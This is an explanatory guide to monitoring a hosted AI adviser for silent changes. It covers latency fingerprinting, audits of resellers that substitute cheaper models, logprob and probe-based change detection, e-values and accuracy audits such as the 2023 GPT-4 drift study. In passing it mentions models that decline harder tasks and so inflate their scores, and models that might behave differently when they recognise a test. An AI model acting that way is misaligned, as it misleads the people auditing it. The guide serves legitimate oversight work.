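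The researchers partly overcame the noise with machine learning. They computed 36 features from the arrival times and sizes of data packets, such as how bursty the traffic was. They then trained a neural network on these features to recognise ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, using about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model. The network's F1 score, which combines false and missed identifications and equals 100% when there are none, was 85% on traffic from another day, 74% on traffic from another country and 71% on traffic through a VPN.

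This is an impressive result for a method that ignores the text, but the network was choosing among ten known models, whereas the supervisor wants to know whether one model still behaves as it did some months ago. The fall from 85% to 71% should also worry her, because the researchers attributed it to the connection and not to the models. If the laboratory moved to another building or switched on a VPN, its timings could shift in a way that looks like a change made by the provider.

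A new harness can be just as disruptive. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used clicks, scrolls and key presses, and the intervals between them, to try to identify which of 14 models was operating a web browser. Within one harness they reached F1 scores of up to 96%, and the intervals were the most useful clue in the task they analysed most closely. When they trained a classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it performed close to chance. The laboratory should therefore keep a separate timing baseline for each harness and start a new one whenever the harness changes.

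### Does unusual timing point to a changed model?

Two audits from 2026 help test how well timing works as a detector, because each measured timing and also identified the model without relying on the text of its answers. Both examined companies that resell access to other companies' models. A laboratory that buys directly from the developer runs less risk of outright substitution, but can still use the audits' findings on timing.

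Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways, which are services that offer many developers' models through one interface. Their tool, GateScope, has 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography. They asked each question five times for each model on each gateway, all from a single location. The recorded times include up to 15 retries. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with the gateways' names masked as in the original:

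| Service | Coefficient of variation, mathematics | Coefficient of variation, science | Answers identified as GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official interface | 0.63 | 0.67 | 98% |
| `b*ie` | 1.10 | 1.05 | 47% |
| `o*er` | 0.92 | 1.00 | 93% |
| `a*yi` | 0.68 | 0.72 | 62% |
| `a*ix` | 0.25 | 0.27 | 88% |

The gateway `b*ie` fits the suspicion that erratic response times mean a changing model, but `o*er` and `a*yi` do not. The response times of `o*er` were nearly as erratic, yet almost all its answers looked like GPT-4o. More than a third of the answers from `a*yi` did not look like GPT-4o, although its response times were about as steady as the official interface's. A supervisor who relied on the spread of response times would have wrongly suspected `o*er` instead of `a*yi`.

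Lin and colleagues treat latency only as a supporting signal, since load, routing, the network and the model can all affect it, and the total time does not show how much each contributed. Their published ranges may also have been rescaled. On the mathematics questions, the slowest reply took between 45.5 and 45.8 times as long as the fastest on each of the eleven services, and the ratios for the other subjects agree just as closely. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so somebody should repeat them before anyone relies on the individual values.

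The other audit looked at "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in places where the developers do not, without documenting where they get it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. In late 2025 they tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. On 11 of the 24, the text of the answers matched a different model from the one advertised, and on another 3 the match was poor. On medical examination questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time, while the three shadow versions averaged 37%.

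Zhang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each endpoint's response times by that of the official service. They did this for two sets of questions, which gave 48 pairs of endpoint and question set. The ratio was above 1.20 in 31 pairs and above 2.00 in 17 (35%). All 17 involved endpoints sold as Gemini or DeepSeek models.

This instability had little to do with which model was answering. For each endpoint, the paper also lists whether the timing ratio exceeded 2.00 on either benchmark and whether the text raised doubts about the model's identity. Timing was unstable for 7 of the 14 endpoints with doubtful text and 5 of the 10 without, which is half of each group, so in this small sample unstable timing did not help identify substitution. Two of the endpoints sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and neither crossed the timing threshold.

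A wide spread in response times is hard to interpret because it can have different causes. On competition mathematics, one service's version of DeepSeek-Reasoner had 3.0 times the official spread in response time and 3.2 times the official spread in token counts, so most of the variation in time probably came from varying reply lengths. Another service's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 4.7 times the official spread in response time, but its token counts varied slightly less than the official ones, so its delays must have come mainly from something else, such as queues, retries or slow servers.

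For variation in latency, a limit taken from the laboratory's own baseline is safer than a universal one. Zhang and colleagues recommend that auditors flag a service when its coefficient of variation for latency, measured over at least three sessions, exceeds 0.15. But Lin and colleagues measured values between 0.35 and 0.67 for the official GPT-4o service, so a limit of 0.15 on individual replies would flag the genuine service.

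Most laboratories should not include response time among the few metrics that trigger an alarm. The median number of reasoning tokens used on the fixed heat-treatment question is a better candidate, because a lasting fall is a specific change that could affect the advice. Such a fall would not show that the advice is worse, since the provider may have trained the model to reach the same answer in fewer steps.

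### Timing combined with a second signal

Timing is more useful when a suspected fault should also produce a second sign. For example, if a service stores complete answers and replays them instead of running the model, repeated answers should be both unusually fast and identical. A laboratory that repeated a calculation five times to check the adviser's consistency would get five copies of one answer and mistake them for agreement. Prompt caching is different because it saves work on processing the question but still generates each answer afresh.

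In July 2026, Bruckner looked for replayed answers, which he reasoned should not vary and should arrive abnormally fast. Neither sign is enough alone, because models often give the same answer every time to a simple question (Qwen3-Max chose 42 in all 30 attempts at a random number between 1 and 100), and a quick reply may only mean that the server wasn't busy. His data contained 2,040 combinations of model, question and language in which every answer was identical. The median response time was less than half the model's usual time in only 14 of these, and all 14 still took as long as an ordinary short reply, far longer than the near-instant response a stored answer would produce.

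## Fixed probes: has the model changed at all?

The adviser's replies to a probe, a fixed request sent many times, are better evidence of whether its model has changed than its response times, which depend on too many other things. The probe need not be about metallurgy; one of the most sensitive that researchers have tested is the single letter "x".

### Log probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the most likely tokens at each step, as well as the text. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so 0 means certainty and lower values mean less likely tokens. For example, −0.10 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, −2.50 to about 8% and −4.00 to about 2%.

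Log probabilities contain much more information than the text. Suppose an update lowers the probability of the model's most likely first token from 90% to 85%. If the supervisor saw only the tokens, she would need nearly 700 replies each from before and after the update to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. With log probabilities, she can read the probability directly from each reply, and the only error comes from the rounding noise that makes results differ between identical requests.

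### Logprob tracking, step by step

The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares such readings from two periods. Suppose the laboratory's script sends "x" to the adviser once an hour and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities. The supervisor wants to compare the 24 readings from a day in spring with the 24 from a day in autumn. She first averages each token's log probability over each day:

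| Token | Spring average | Autumn average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| Second | −2.50 | −2.30 | 0.20 |
| Third | −4.00 | −4.30 | 0.30 |

The test statistic S is the mean of the absolute differences:

S = (0.06 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 ≈ 0.187

Services return log probabilities for only the top few tokens, between 5 and 20 in this study, so a token may be missing from some replies. When that happens, the method assigns it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.

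To find out whether 0.187 is more than noise, she uses a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "spring" and "autumn" are arbitrary, and any other division of the 48 readings should give a similar S. A script shuffles all 48 readings into two groups of 24 and recalculates S, repeating this 1,000 times. If 3 of the shuffles give an S of at least 0.187, the p-value is 3/1,000 = 0.003, so noise alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 1,000.

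That is strong evidence from a single planned comparison. It would not pass the strict limit of 0.056% for twenty daily metrics, and 1,000 shuffles are too few to measure a p-value that small. The supervisor can run 20,000 shuffles, which takes only computing time, or treat the result as a reason to repeat the probe.

The shuffling is only valid if the two sets of readings would be interchangeable when the model hasn't changed. Readings from a quiet night and a busy afternoon may not be interchangeable, because server load affects the noise. Taking readings throughout a full day in each period removes most of this problem.

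### How small a change can it detect?

To measure sensitivity, the same researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each, or 290 in all. They made some versions by training the model further on 1 to 512 example conversations, and others by deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They then used each method to compare the models with their altered versions and with themselves, and tested how well it distinguished the two cases.

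The researchers scored the methods by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detected changes against false alarms at every alarm limit. This area equals the chance that a comparison involving a real change gets a higher score than one involving no change. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
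| Knowledge test of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing (explained below) | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The first two intervals overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

An AUC of 0.915 averages over alterations that range from barely measurable to ruinous, and over alarm limits that include some the supervisor would never use because they give too many false alarms. It therefore does not mean that she would catch 91.5% of changes. The models tested were also small, and nobody has shown that the figure holds for a flagship model.

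All three methods had trouble with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter beside them. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, one ordinary fine-tuning step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step. It took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as a single ordinary one. Even the most sensitive probe could therefore miss a change that a provider makes to a model's behaviour with a lightly trained adapter.

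### How often do hosted models change?

Because the probe is so cheap, the researchers could send "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025 to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public.

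The monitoring periods add up to 42.8 endpoint-years, so the average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rate differed greatly between companies:

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
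| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |

At the average rate, OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have changed about six times, so it is probably not luck that none did. One of the two changes on Azure affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which is another reason for the supervisor to log the route as well as the model.

The count leaves out many smaller changes. The researchers compared each day's readings with the previous day's. Because they had no confirmed changes to calibrate against, they counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the log probabilities moved by 1 on average, which makes a token about 2.7 times more or less likely. The shift in the worked example would not have counted. A gradual drift over several weeks would not count either, because no two consecutive days would differ enough.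 A laboratory should therefore also compare new readings with a fixed baseline from months earlier.

The 37 may not all have been real changes either. The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A second field study found a higher rate. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) monitored 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, but it is based on only 3.3 endpoint-years of monitoring. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, in which the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026.

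### Probes for endpoints that return only text

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. The logprob researchers tried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Of the 710 that replied, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. For the rest, the supervisor has to work with the text of the replies.

**Model equality testing** compares whole passages. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts and collected about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. To compare two sets of continuations, they counted the positions at which two texts had the same token. Suppose two texts collected in spring match at 20 positions on average, two collected in autumn at 22, and one from each season at only 17. The distance between the sets is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. If the model had not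 changed, texts from different seasons would match about as often as texts from the same season, and the distance would be near zero. A permutation test gives the p-value.

In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked models (watermarking biases the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognise its text) a median of 77.4% of the time. It was much less likely to detect a model whose only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to check 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They also found that fine-tuning a model on computer code changed its continuations of Wikipedia extracts. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so its effects are rarely confined to one subject, which helps to explain why a probe unrelated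 to the laboratory's work can detect a change.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a related method, which compares the endpoint with an authentic copy of the model that the user runs locally. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method uses one reply per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, and it needs the copy's token probabilities. Because it requires a local copy, it can't be used for an adviser whose weights are not public.

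Testing with **border inputs** takes far fewer requests. A border input is a prompt for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice. If one token's score is higher by d, and no other token is in contention, the model picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises d from 0 to 0.05. At T = 1, the probability rises from 50% to 51%, a change too small to notice. At T = 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99%. For an ordinary prompt, where one token is well ahead, the model would give the same answer before and after the update.

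Rounding makes exact ties common enough to find by trial and error. Chauvin and colleagues sent each of many very short prompts three times at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer as border inputs. They tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found a border input on 76% of the endpoints without paying for any reasoning. To monitor an endpoint, they took 50 reference samples of each border input, then three new samples of each of five border inputs at every check. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, their method, B3IT, reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year of hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

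B3IT may not work on the kind of model that gives scientific advice. Many hosted models now reject or ignore the temperature setting. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because the user can't see the model's first token, and Chauvin and colleagues could not apply the method to two endpoints for this reason. Leshin and colleagues note that the user may have to find new border inputs after each change, since the ties may have moved.

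**Multiple-choice probes** demand less of the endpoint. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from fixed options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have stable preferences that differ from one model to the next. The researchers stored 1,000 reference answers to each of five probes. For each audit, they collected 50 new answers per probe and tested whether the proportions had shifted. They combined the five p-values so that a large shift in one probe could outweigh little change in the other four.

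They tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by substituting each for every other. They switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting. For the four models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The main gap in the evidence is that they tested swaps between models, some of them close relatives such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but not the very small updates in TinyChange.

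### Identifying the model from single words

The supervisor may also want to know which model is answering, for instance if she suspects that an alias has moved to a newer snapshot. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) used requests such as "Name a bird. Reply with one word only." and recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer. To identify an endpoint, he calculated how likely each model was to give the endpoint's answers and chose the most likely model. If one model says "heron" six times as often as another, each "heron" multiplies the odds in its favour by six. With forty answers, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

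Parikh then checked 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the other four was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, and another was probably the right model with reasoning switched off. He could not resolve the remaining two. The whole audit cost $7.20.

Identification is less sensitive than a test for change. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 gave detectably different answers, but 18 of those 22 were still closest to the model their hosts claimed to serve. An update to the adviser could likewise shift its answers without making them resemble another model's. The method can also only identify models already in its collection, so if the provider switched to a model released last week, the new model would be misidentified as an older, related one.

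Bruckner used similar questions to verify a claimed identity instead of choosing from a list. With 240 one-word replies, he could set the limit so that about 9.5% of genuine models failed and 9.5% of impostors passed, which is too many errors for a daily alarm. He also did not measure how much a model's answers drift over several months. Parikh provides some evidence on this. For 14 models, the most common answers matched those from weeks to three months earlier on 89% of questions, about as well as two halves of a single day's answers matched each other.

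### Checking continuously with e-values

A supervisor who runs any of these tests every day can set a stricter limit to avoid false alarms, but then she has to fix the number of tests in advance. E-values let her check the evidence after every reading and keep testing for as long as she likes.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the model has not changed. It works like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose the supervisor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the model has changed, reinvesting whatever she has. If the model has not changed, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore raise an alarm as soon as she reaches $20, without deciding beforehand how many readings to take.

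One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.04 becomes 2.5, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.71. Multiplying the e-values of successive readings combines their evidence. Four readings in a row with p = 0.04 give 2.5⁴ ≈ 39, which passes the limit of 20, although none of the four would be strong evidence alone.

This calculation can be slow to detect a change that follows a quiet period. While nothing changes, the product typically shrinks by almost a fifth with each reading, so after a quiet month it would be about 0.003. If a real change then produced readings of p = 0.04, the product would take ten days to reach the limit instead of four. A common remedy is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The guarantee then applies to the time between false alarms. With a limit of 90, the supervisor can expect at least 90 daily readings between false alarms on average,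 or at most about one false alarm a quarter. Balancing false alarms against delay is a classical problem in statistics called change-point detection, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating the monitoring of language models as a case of it.

The other pitfall is a baseline sample that is unusual by chance. Every later reading will then look slightly different from it, and the product will grow even though the model hasn't changed. The baseline sample should therefore be much larger than the later ones.

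Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor uses e-values. Every few hours, the system sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how far the replies to each prompt have moved from the baseline, and a permutation test turns the total into a p-value. When the accumulated evidence passes a limit, the system records a change and uses the latest replies as its new baseline.

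In tests on self-hosted models, the system detected a different model, a new version, different serving software and coarser rounding of the weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Choosing a probe

| Method | What the endpoint must allow | Requests per check | Reported cost | Changes it detected in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities | 1 an hour, pooled over many hours | $0.14 a year | One step of fine-tuning |
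| Border inputs (B3IT) | Near-zero temperature, visible first token | 15 | $2.20 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably |
| Model equality testing | Text only | About 250 | Under $1 per audit | Quantisation, watermarks, fine-tuning |
| Stability Monitor | Text only | 800 | Not reported | New version, quantisation, serving software |
| Multiple-choice probes | Text only, little or no reasoning | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | A different model, including close relatives |
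| One-word identification | Text only | 40 or more | About 7 cents per endpoint | A different model from a known list |

If the adviser's endpoint returns log probabilities, the materials laboratory should use logprob tracking, since no other method is as cheap or as sensitive. If it doesn't, a daily set of multiple-choice probes is probably the best substitute, and would cost less than $20 a year even at the highest price in the table.

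### What an alarm leaves open

A sensitive probe will detect many changes that make no difference to a heat-treatment schedule. S gives every token equal weight, so in the worked example the largest contribution came from a token whose probability fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. A detected change also doesn't show that the answers got worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes, only the spelling of the tokens had changed and not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the host's software split text into tokens. When Stability Monitor reported a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

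Some endpoints vary so much that an alarm carries no information. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues recorded a change at almost every check of one model hosted by DeepInfra, but none when its developer, Moonshot, served the same model.

An alarm also doesn't show that the provider has replaced the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to models whose weights had not changed. Model equality testing wrongly flagged a different model in 67% of cases, and the rank-based test did so in 53%. Their own method, based on which tool a model picks when it has several equivalent ones, such as three calendar programs, was wrong in only 7%. An auditor who wants to accuse a reseller of fraud needs to distinguish a new system prompt from a new model. This distinction matters less to the supervisor, because a new system prompt also changes the adviser, and she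 would want to know about it.

She can often detect added text more simply, by checking the bill. Providers usually charge for every token the model reads, so if the number of input tokens billed for a fixed probe rises from one week to the next, somebody has probably put text in front of it or changed how the service counts tokens. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. But the check can miss added text. Five models correctly gave the current date although the bill showed no extra tokens.

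### Changes that a probe can miss

A one-token probe can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as one that makes the model end its answers sooner. The answer lengths in the laboratory's log would show shorter answers more directly.

A probe can also miss a fault if it reaches a server that is working properly. During Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, for example, a probe script with its own account might have received normal replies for weeks while one engineer got bad ones. The laboratory should send some of its probes through the accounts and routes that the engineers use.

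The most serious gap in a script that sends "x" straight to the model is that it bypasses the harness. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, a direct probe with fixed settings would not have detected the change. The supervisor should send the same multiple-choice probe once directly and once through the harness, and keep a separate baseline for each. If only the results through the harness shift, the harness is the likely cause. Neither probe would reveal a fault that appears three hours into a session, after the harness has condensed the earlier conversation, because each probe starts a new session.

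## Metric audits: is the advice getting worse?

The supervisor can use a probe to tell whether the adviser has changed, but not whether its heat-treatment schedules are now worse. To find that out, she needs a metric audit, which is a scheduled test on problems whose answers she already knows. The statistics are fairly simple, but deciding what counts as a right answer is harder, as the best-known audit of this kind showed in 2023.

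### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two snapshots of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart. These are some of their results:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (1,000 questions) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
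| The same code after removing any text that is not code | 52% | 70% |
| Medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches, asked through a harness | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The code result does not show that GPT-4 had got worse, although many readers took the first two rows as proof that it had. The June model had started putting formatting marks before and after its programs, and the website that tested them could not run programs with these marks. When the researchers removed the marks, the June programs passed more often than the March ones, but with 50 problems the improvement could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 if the two samples are treated as independent).

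The prime-number result is harder to interpret. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March model did so, in replies averaging 638 characters, but the June model's replies averaged only 4. The June model called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime), and since half of them were prime, it scored little better than chance. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March model got only 59.6% right, so most of its advantage came from writing out the steps.

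Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a talk that October that the study contained no evidence of lost capability. Their full critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), concerns the first version of the study, which tested primality on 500 primes and no composites. They tested 500 composites and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite". On a test with only primes, this change looks like a collapse in capability. They also objected that the study marked code as wrong because of its formatting, without checking whether the code was correct.

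The figures in the table come from the revised version, which adds 500 composites, so the objection about primes does not apply to them directly. The two sets of composites also differed in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March model could apparently recognise composites with small factors, such as 16,450, but not products of two larger primes, such as 31 × 37.

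The critique rests on a distinction between capability and behaviour, since a model can have an ability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. The June model could still write working code, but no longer in the form the test required. The evidence on prime numbers is weaker in both directions, because nobody showed that the June model could still work through the steps if prompted differently.

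A laboratory needs to know about changes in format as well as losses of ability, because extra text around correct code can still break a script that runs the code directly. An engineer can fix a change of format with a line of code or a reworded prompt, but lost ability may require a different model. The supervisor should therefore give every answer two marks, one for whether it was usable as delivered and one for whether it was correct once any extra text had been removed. On code, the June model would have scored 10% on the first and 70% on the second.

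### Build a test from solved problems

The materials laboratory can build its test from problems its engineers have already solved. Suppose the supervisor picks 200 that resemble routine requests and 100 that are unfamiliar. If the adviser gets 95% of the routine problems and 80% of the unfamiliar ones right, as before, it will score 190 + 80 = 270 out of 300, or 90%.

Two engineers should agree on each answer before any model sees the question. For example, one item might ask about a steel part that can spend 1,000 hours at 550 °C: how many hours at 600 °C would be equivalent, by the Larson–Miller formula with a constant of 20? Engineers use this formula to trade temperature against time. It keeps T × (20 + log₁₀ t) constant, where T is the temperature in kelvin and t the time in hours:

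823 × (20 + 3) = 873 × (20 + log₁₀ t), so log₁₀ t ≈ 1.68 and t ≈ 48 hours

An adviser that forgot to convert to kelvin would answer 12 hours. The engineers might accept anything from 46 to 50 hours, which allows for rounding but not for that mistake. They should also write down how to mark less tidy replies:

| Reply | Rule |
|---|---|
| Different units ("2 days") | Convert, then mark |
| No units | Wrong, unless the question specified them |
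| A range ("40 to 60 hours") | Right only if the whole range is within the tolerance |
| Two answers | Mark the one the adviser recommends; wrong if it does not choose |
| A refusal | Count separately |
| A reply cut off by a length limit | Raise the limit, run it again and log both |

Refusals need their own count because they can distort the score in either direction. If the adviser gets 255 problems right and 25 wrong and declines 20, it is right on 85% of all the problems but 91% of those it answered. A supervisor who looked only at the second figure would think the adviser had improved. *How we test AI models and detect drift*, the methodology page of AI Stupid Level, an independent website that retests commercial models, describes a reasonable approach. The site leaves declined tasks out of a model's score but shows how many tasks the model attempted, because models tend to decline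 the harder ones.

A script should put each problem to the adviser in a fresh session, once through the engineers' harness and once directly to the model with all settings fixed. The harness run can reveal faults that a direct test would miss. In one example from the last row of the 2023 table, the March model correctly identified two people as Democrats, but the harness expected the reply in another format and returned an error. The fixed settings in the direct runs keep the scores comparable from one audit to the next. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests all models with a uniform setup for a similar reason when it compares their coding skills, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

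At 2,000 tokens per answer, 300 answers come to 600,000 tokens, which cost about $7 at the GPT-4.1 price of $12 per million that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used. Engineers' time will cost much more, especially if they mark the answers by hand.

The laboratory should store every reply in full and give the test a version number. If an engineer later finds a mistake in the answer key, the supervisor can re-mark the old replies with the corrected key and so judge both periods by the same rules.

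### Keep the answers away from the adviser

If the adviser has seen the answer to a question before, the question tests its memory instead of its ability. Problems from the laboratory's published papers may be in the model's training data, so questions drawn from unpublished work are safer. Every audit also gives the provider a copy of the questions. The supervisor should check whether the contract allows the provider to train on them, and should keep the answer key out of the requests.

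An adviser with tools may also find the answers during the test, for example if its file search covers the shared drive where an engineer saved them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research institute guards against this in its coding tests. The institute blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history after the original bug report, because that part includes the human solution.

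The engineers can spoil the test by adjusting the harness until the score rises. The adviser may then do better on these 300 problems without improving on anything else.

To check for leakage, the supervisor can keep another 60 problems in reserve and use them once. If the adviser scores much higher on the familiar 300 than on the fresh 60, those 300 have probably leaked. At a score of about 90%, the gap has to reach about eight points to be significant at the 5% level, so this check can miss smaller differences. She can also change a number in an old question. If the steel part starts at 540 °C instead of 550 °C, the right answer falls to 26 hours, and an adviser that still answers 48 is probably remembering the original answer. Neither check would reveal a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test.

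### Check the grader for drift

A script can mark numerical answers and run code, but it cannot judge a critique of a derivation. Many laboratories would use a second language model to grade such critiques, but a hosted grader can drift just as the adviser can.

Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, and the grader fails 2% of right answers and passes 5% of wrong ones. The measured score is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 88.7%. If an update makes the grader stricter, so that it fails 8% of right answers, the score drops to 83.3% although the adviser has not changed. Grader drift can also hide a real decline. If the adviser fell to 84%, and the grader still failed 2% of right answers but now passed 40% of wrong ones, the measured score would still be 88.7%.

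At each audit, the current grader should mark the stored baseline replies again along with the new ones. The baseline replies have not changed, so if their marks shift by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader has changed. The laboratory can also use its frozen reference model as the grader, if that model is good enough. A grader normally needs to see the answer key, so this also keeps the key in the laboratory.

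An engineer should also mark a sample by hand, because an automated grader can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a software project) reviewed 296 changes written by AI and would have rejected many that had passed the automated tests. Their objections included damage to other parts of the program and poor code quality. Human judgements also vary, which METR took into account. The laboratory can reduce the effect of this variation by mixing old and new replies and hiding the dates from whoever marks them.

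### How many problems does the audit need?

Suppose the adviser's true accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. If the supervisor uses different problems in spring and autumn, the number she needs in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16) / (0.90 − 0.84)² ≈ 490

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power). With 300 problems in each period, that chance would be about 59%.

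She can do better by asking the same 300 problems both times, because she can then compare each answer with its predecessor:

| | Right in autumn | Wrong in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Right in spring | 240 | 30 |
| Wrong in spring | 12 | 18 |

The score has fallen from 270 to 252, or from 90% to 84%. McNemar's test uses only the 42 problems whose result changed. If the adviser had stayed the same, each of these would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The test statistic measures how far the split of 30 to 12 is from even:

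(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.71

This gives a p-value of about 0.0055. An exact calculation, which treats the 42 problems as coin tosses, gives 0.008. If the supervisor had ignored the pairing and compared 270 out of 300 with 252 out of 300, she would have got 0.029. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 2 to 10 points, so she can be fairly confident that the adviser got worse, but not about how much. When about 14% of results change, as here, 300 paired problems have close to 80% power to detect a six-point fall.

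Results normally change in both directions. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Even an unchanged model will give some different answers on a second run, and McNemar's test allows for this because such changes should roughly cancel out.

If the supervisor edits the test after seeing the baseline results, the adviser can appear to get worse when it hasn't changed. Suppose she drops the 30 problems that the adviser got wrong. It now has a perfect score on the remaining 270, so its next result can only be the same or lower. If 12 answers go wrong through ordinary variation, its score will appear to have fallen to 96%. She should therefore settle the list of problems first and then run a new baseline.

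The test also assumes that the problems are independent. If ten of them depend on the same property of one alloy, a single new misconception could cause the adviser to get all ten wrong, and the p-value would overstate the evidence.

### Weekly batches: control charts and CUSUM

If the supervisor runs the audit once a quarter, a decline can go unnoticed for three months. Marking 50 problems a week spreads the work more evenly and covers all 300 every six weeks. She should shuffle the problems into batches with the same mix of routine and unfamiliar ones, or a hard batch will look like a decline.

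At the baseline failure rate of 10%, she expects 5 failures in 50. A control chart plots the weekly count against a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the expected value. With the formula in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, the upper limit is

0.10 + 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) = 0.227, or 11.4 failures

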